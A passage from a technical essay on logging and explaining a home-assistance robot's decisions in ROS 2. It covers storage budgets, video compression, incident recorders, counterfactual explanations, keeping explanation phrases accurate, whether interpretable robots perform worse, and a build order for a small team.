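ros2probe can miss messages that an explanation needs. It cannot record messages that programs on one computer exchange through shared memory, as the home robot's programs might. It also records nothing from a topic without subscribers, because ROS 2 does not send those messages. If the planner published its rejected options only for the trace, ros2probe alone would miss them, so designers would do better to write such events straight to a file.

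### A storage budget for the home robot

Suppose a robot records 20 decision events a second at 300 bytes each, and has one colour camera that takes 30 images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels with three bytes per pixel.

- Decision events: 20 × 300 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.5 gigabytes a day.
- Uncompressed video: 640 × 480 × 3 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 terabytes a day.

The storage needed for one day of video would hold more than twelve years of decision events. Real recordings are similarly lopsided. *Boxi* (2025) describes a box of sensors for research robots that produces about 25 gigabytes in ten minutes, or 3.6 terabytes if it ran all day. Data from motion sensors, status reports and diagnostics make up only a small part of that. One of the box's computers used 72% of its processor capacity during recording.

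The storage device also has to write data as fast as it arrives. The robot's video would arrive at about 28 megabytes a second. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a Raspberry Pi's memory card fell behind at about 33 megabytes a second, and the waiting messages piled up in the computer's memory. A cheap home robot with a single camera would be close to that limit.

### What compression saves and loses

Lossless compression makes a file smaller without changing its contents, whereas lossy compression removes detail that people are unlikely to notice. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-DM*, tested both on collections of robot recordings. One collection, from a single camera with the same resolution as the home robot's, shrank from 387 gigabytes to 115 with lossless compression and to 5.3 with lossy compression.

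These ratios are only a rough guide for the home robot because the originals were not raw video. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not require them to keep video.

| Stored data | One day | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Decision events | 0.5 GB | 95 GB |
| Uncompressed video | 2.4 TB | 437 TB |
| Video with lossless compression | 0.7 TB | 129 TB |
| Video with lossy compression | 33 GB | 6 TB |
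| Lossy video of one five-minute incident a day | 0.1 GB | 21 GB |

Lossy compression makes continuous video practical, at least for a few days. Chen and colleagues also found that a robot trained on data compressed 75-fold did its task as well as before. But training averages over many images, while an investigation may depend on one. Compression could blur out the earring, or change the image just enough that fall detector 4.2 returns 0.79, below the threshold, when an engineer reruns it.

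Designers can avoid this by keeping an exact copy of the image behind each decision to touch a person. Each image takes up 0.9 megabytes, so a hundred of them need less space than four seconds of raw video.

Compression also takes processor time, so the robot should probably do it after recording. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small satellite that ran ROS 2 and saved its experiments in bags. In ground tests, compressing a 5-gigabyte bag to 4 gigabytes and closing the file took about ten minutes. The recorder could also leave the bag's database unfinished, which would make the data hard to recover. Lupu and colleagues switched compression off during recording and compressed the files before sending them to Earth. The home robot could wait until it was on its charging station.

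### What an incident recorder misses

The method in the last row of the table needs by far the least storage for video. It also protects the woman's privacy, because the robot overwrites its images unless an incident occurs.

Such a recorder misses routine activity as well as incidents that the robot fails to notice. Suppose the fall detector returned 0.79 on thirty occasions in March while the woman was stretching. The robot did nothing, so the recorder saved nothing, and an expert who studied only the false rescue would think it was a freak event. To choose a better threshold, the expert also needs cases in which the robot nearly acted and cases in which it rightly acted.

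Designers can keep most of this information by recording decision events and detector scores all the time and restricting only the video. The March scores would remain, but nobody could look at the images that produced them. Saving one random image a day from the detector's borderline cases would help, if the woman agreed.

### The price of asking "why this and not that?"

Answering more kinds of question can require more than recording extra data. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a method for answering questions such as "Why did you assist rather than go on tidying?" The robot records every change to the variables that its behaviour tree uses, and the result of every node that runs. When someone asks about a decision, a program restores the situation in which the robot made it, changes one variable at a time and works out whether the robot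 would have made the other choice. For the false rescue, the program would find that the robot would have gone on tidying if *person fallen?* had been false, or if the robot had detected an answer.

If no single change is enough, the program tries two at once, then three. With *N* variables that each have *R* other possible values, the number of combinations of *D* changes is

C(*N*, *D*) × *R*ᴰ

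where C(*N*, *D*) is the number of ways to choose *D* variables out of *N*. For 100 variables with three other values each, that makes 300 single changes, about 45,000 pairs and 4.4 million triples. The program stops as soon as it finds an answer, and the researchers report short running times even for their larger tree. The worst case still gives designers a reason to set a limit.

The tree's structure supplies part of the model that this search needs. Engineers have to enter the rest by hand: which variables each node reads and changes, which actions it can choose, and how the variables affect one another. If they forget to enter that background noise affects *no answer?*, the search will never check the radio, and the explanation given to the woman won't mention it.

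The method also requires each node to give the same result for the same inputs, because the program reruns nodes to test the changes. That rules out a planner that draws random numbers, unless the robot saves them. Deeper explanation restricts the choice of software in other cases too, such as repeatable replay of a whole ROS 2 system.

### Phrases that go out of date

Someone has to write the phrases a robot uses to explain its behaviour, and keep them correct. The "why" button of Koeman and colleagues needs a new dictionary for each application, and the levels proposed by Yan and colleagues also need mappings. If the home robot's program had 60 terms, and the manufacturer wanted separate phrases for operators and users in four languages, its staff would have to write and check 480.

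Keeping the dictionary's translations up to date may take more work than writing them. Suppose that in version 4.3 engineers retrain the fall detector so that it also responds to people who sit on the floor and don't move. The code still calls the belief *fallen(resident)*, and the dictionary still translates it as "I thought you had fallen". If a woman was sitting on the floor to sort photographs, the robot would tell her it thought she had fallen. That explanation would be false even though the trace was accurate, because the detector had correctly recognised that she was sitting still.

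A program can easily detect a term that has no phrase and block the new version until somebody writes one, but it can't easily tell when a phrase's meaning has drifted. The practical remedy is to replay a fixed set of situations before each release and have a person compare the robot's sentences with what it did. This takes hours each time, which is a reason to keep the vocabulary small. Most people would also rather have ten correct sentences than 480 doubtful ones, though they differ in how much detail they want.

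The recording code needs upkeep too. To add a tracepoint inside ROS 2, engineers have to change two software packages and keep them compatible. They also have to decide what the robot should do when recording fails, for instance because the disk is full. The home robot should keep watching for falls, but until somebody fixes the recorder, it could call the operator instead of taking hold of people.

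Since a recorder can alter timing, engineers should test the robot with the same tracing that customers will have. If they test with tracing on and then switch it off to save power, they sell the robot in a configuration that nobody has tested.

### Do explainable robots perform worse?

Making a robot's decisions readable does not necessarily make it worse at its job, though designers may fear that it will. A large enough neural network can imitate any readable program, so the best possible network must be at least as good as the best readable program. But engineers never have the best possible network, only the one that their data and training produced, and a readable program may contain knowledge that this network failed to learn.

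The claim is hard to test in general because there is no agreed measure of readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes using a program's running time and memory use instead of asking people, but a small, fast program can still be hard to understand.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks that had learned simple simulated tasks with decision trees converted from them, which choose each action through a series of yes-or-no tests. On a pole-balancing task, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On one version of a moon-landing task, the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149. But on a task that required making a two-legged figure run, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

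The running figure has several joints that must move together smoothly, and a tree has to cut such movement into steps. The loss may therefore depend on the kind of task. The trees could also have up to 1,024 end points, and the researchers doubt that size alone shows whether people can understand a tree.

Results from robot arms suggest that explicit planning can improve performance. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate modules for perception, planning and movement. Existing neural networks recognise objects and find places to grip them, and an explicit planner chooses the steps. The system had no training on robot data, yet it succeeded more often on average and finished faster than a vision-language-action model that had received extra training on 350 hours of demonstrations. The researchers could also trace the system's failures to particular modules,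 and most came from unstable grips.

TiPToP makes a different trade-off. It looks at the scene once, plans the whole movement and carries it out without looking again. That may be acceptable for packing snacks into a lunchbox, but a robot that turned a person on her side this way would carry on as she pulled away. Shen and colleagues say the system could be made to react as it moves, and consider this important future work. On five of the nine tasks in a separate benchmark, TiPToP beat all the networks that had not trained on similar data, but not on the other four.

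Two hybrids keep the network and add explicit steps:

- Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, turn the instruction into a list of steps and track which one the robot has reached. On a real robot, success rose from 40% to 60%. They also gave the network further training, so the list may not deserve all the credit.
- *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) describes a system that alternates between a network and a conventional motion planner. On 50 simulated household tasks, it made 113% more progress than the network alone. The network had started from a low base, with a success rate of 11.4% in an earlier competition.

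In both cases a recorder could save the explicit part, such as the current step or the planned route. The researchers added these parts to make the robots more capable, and being able to trace them is a by-product.

The evidence suggests that readable rules are a poor substitute for a network in fast, continuous movement, but that explicit plans can help with longer tasks. It therefore does not support a general rule that explainable robots perform worse. The home robot has only two options to choose between, assisting or calling the operator, and makes that choice a few times a year. A readable program for the choice is unlikely to reduce the robot's performance much, even if a network recognises the fall and moves the arm.

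### What a small team should build first

Two design decisions should come before any recording code, because they are expensive to change later. The team should put the choice to touch a person in a program of its own, separate from the networks that see and move. It should also number every image and message, and make each program pass on the numbers of the inputs it used. After that, a team with little money could add features in this order:

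1. *Versions, settings, human commands and a regular sign that the recorder is working.* These take up almost no space, and without them nobody can interpret the rest.
2. *Decision events for actions that could hurt someone,* including the rejected options, their scores and the numbers of the images behind them. All three audiences need this information.
3. *The exact image behind each of these decisions, and a few minutes of video around any incident.* The image lets an expert check the robot's belief against the scene and run the fall detector again.
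4. *One sentence for the operator and one for the user about each such decision,* with the image beside the operator's. There are only a few of these decisions, so the team can check every sentence before each release. The robot should show or speak them before it touches anyone.
5. *A viewer for experts,* with links from each sentence down to the entries behind it. This saves time, but experts can manage with raw files for longer than anyone else can.
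6. *Answers to "why not?"* At first, the robot can take them from the rejected options it already records. A full causal model is worth building only if people keep asking questions that those options don't answer.
7. *Repeatable replay of the whole robot.* This comes last because it can slow the robot's responses and restricts the software the team can use. Until then, the saved images and versions allow engineers to replay the fall detector on its own.

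After each step, the team should run the robot on its own computer with and without the new feature, and compare delays, lost messages and behaviour. If the fall detector starts to miss images, the team should record less video before it cuts any decision events from the recording.
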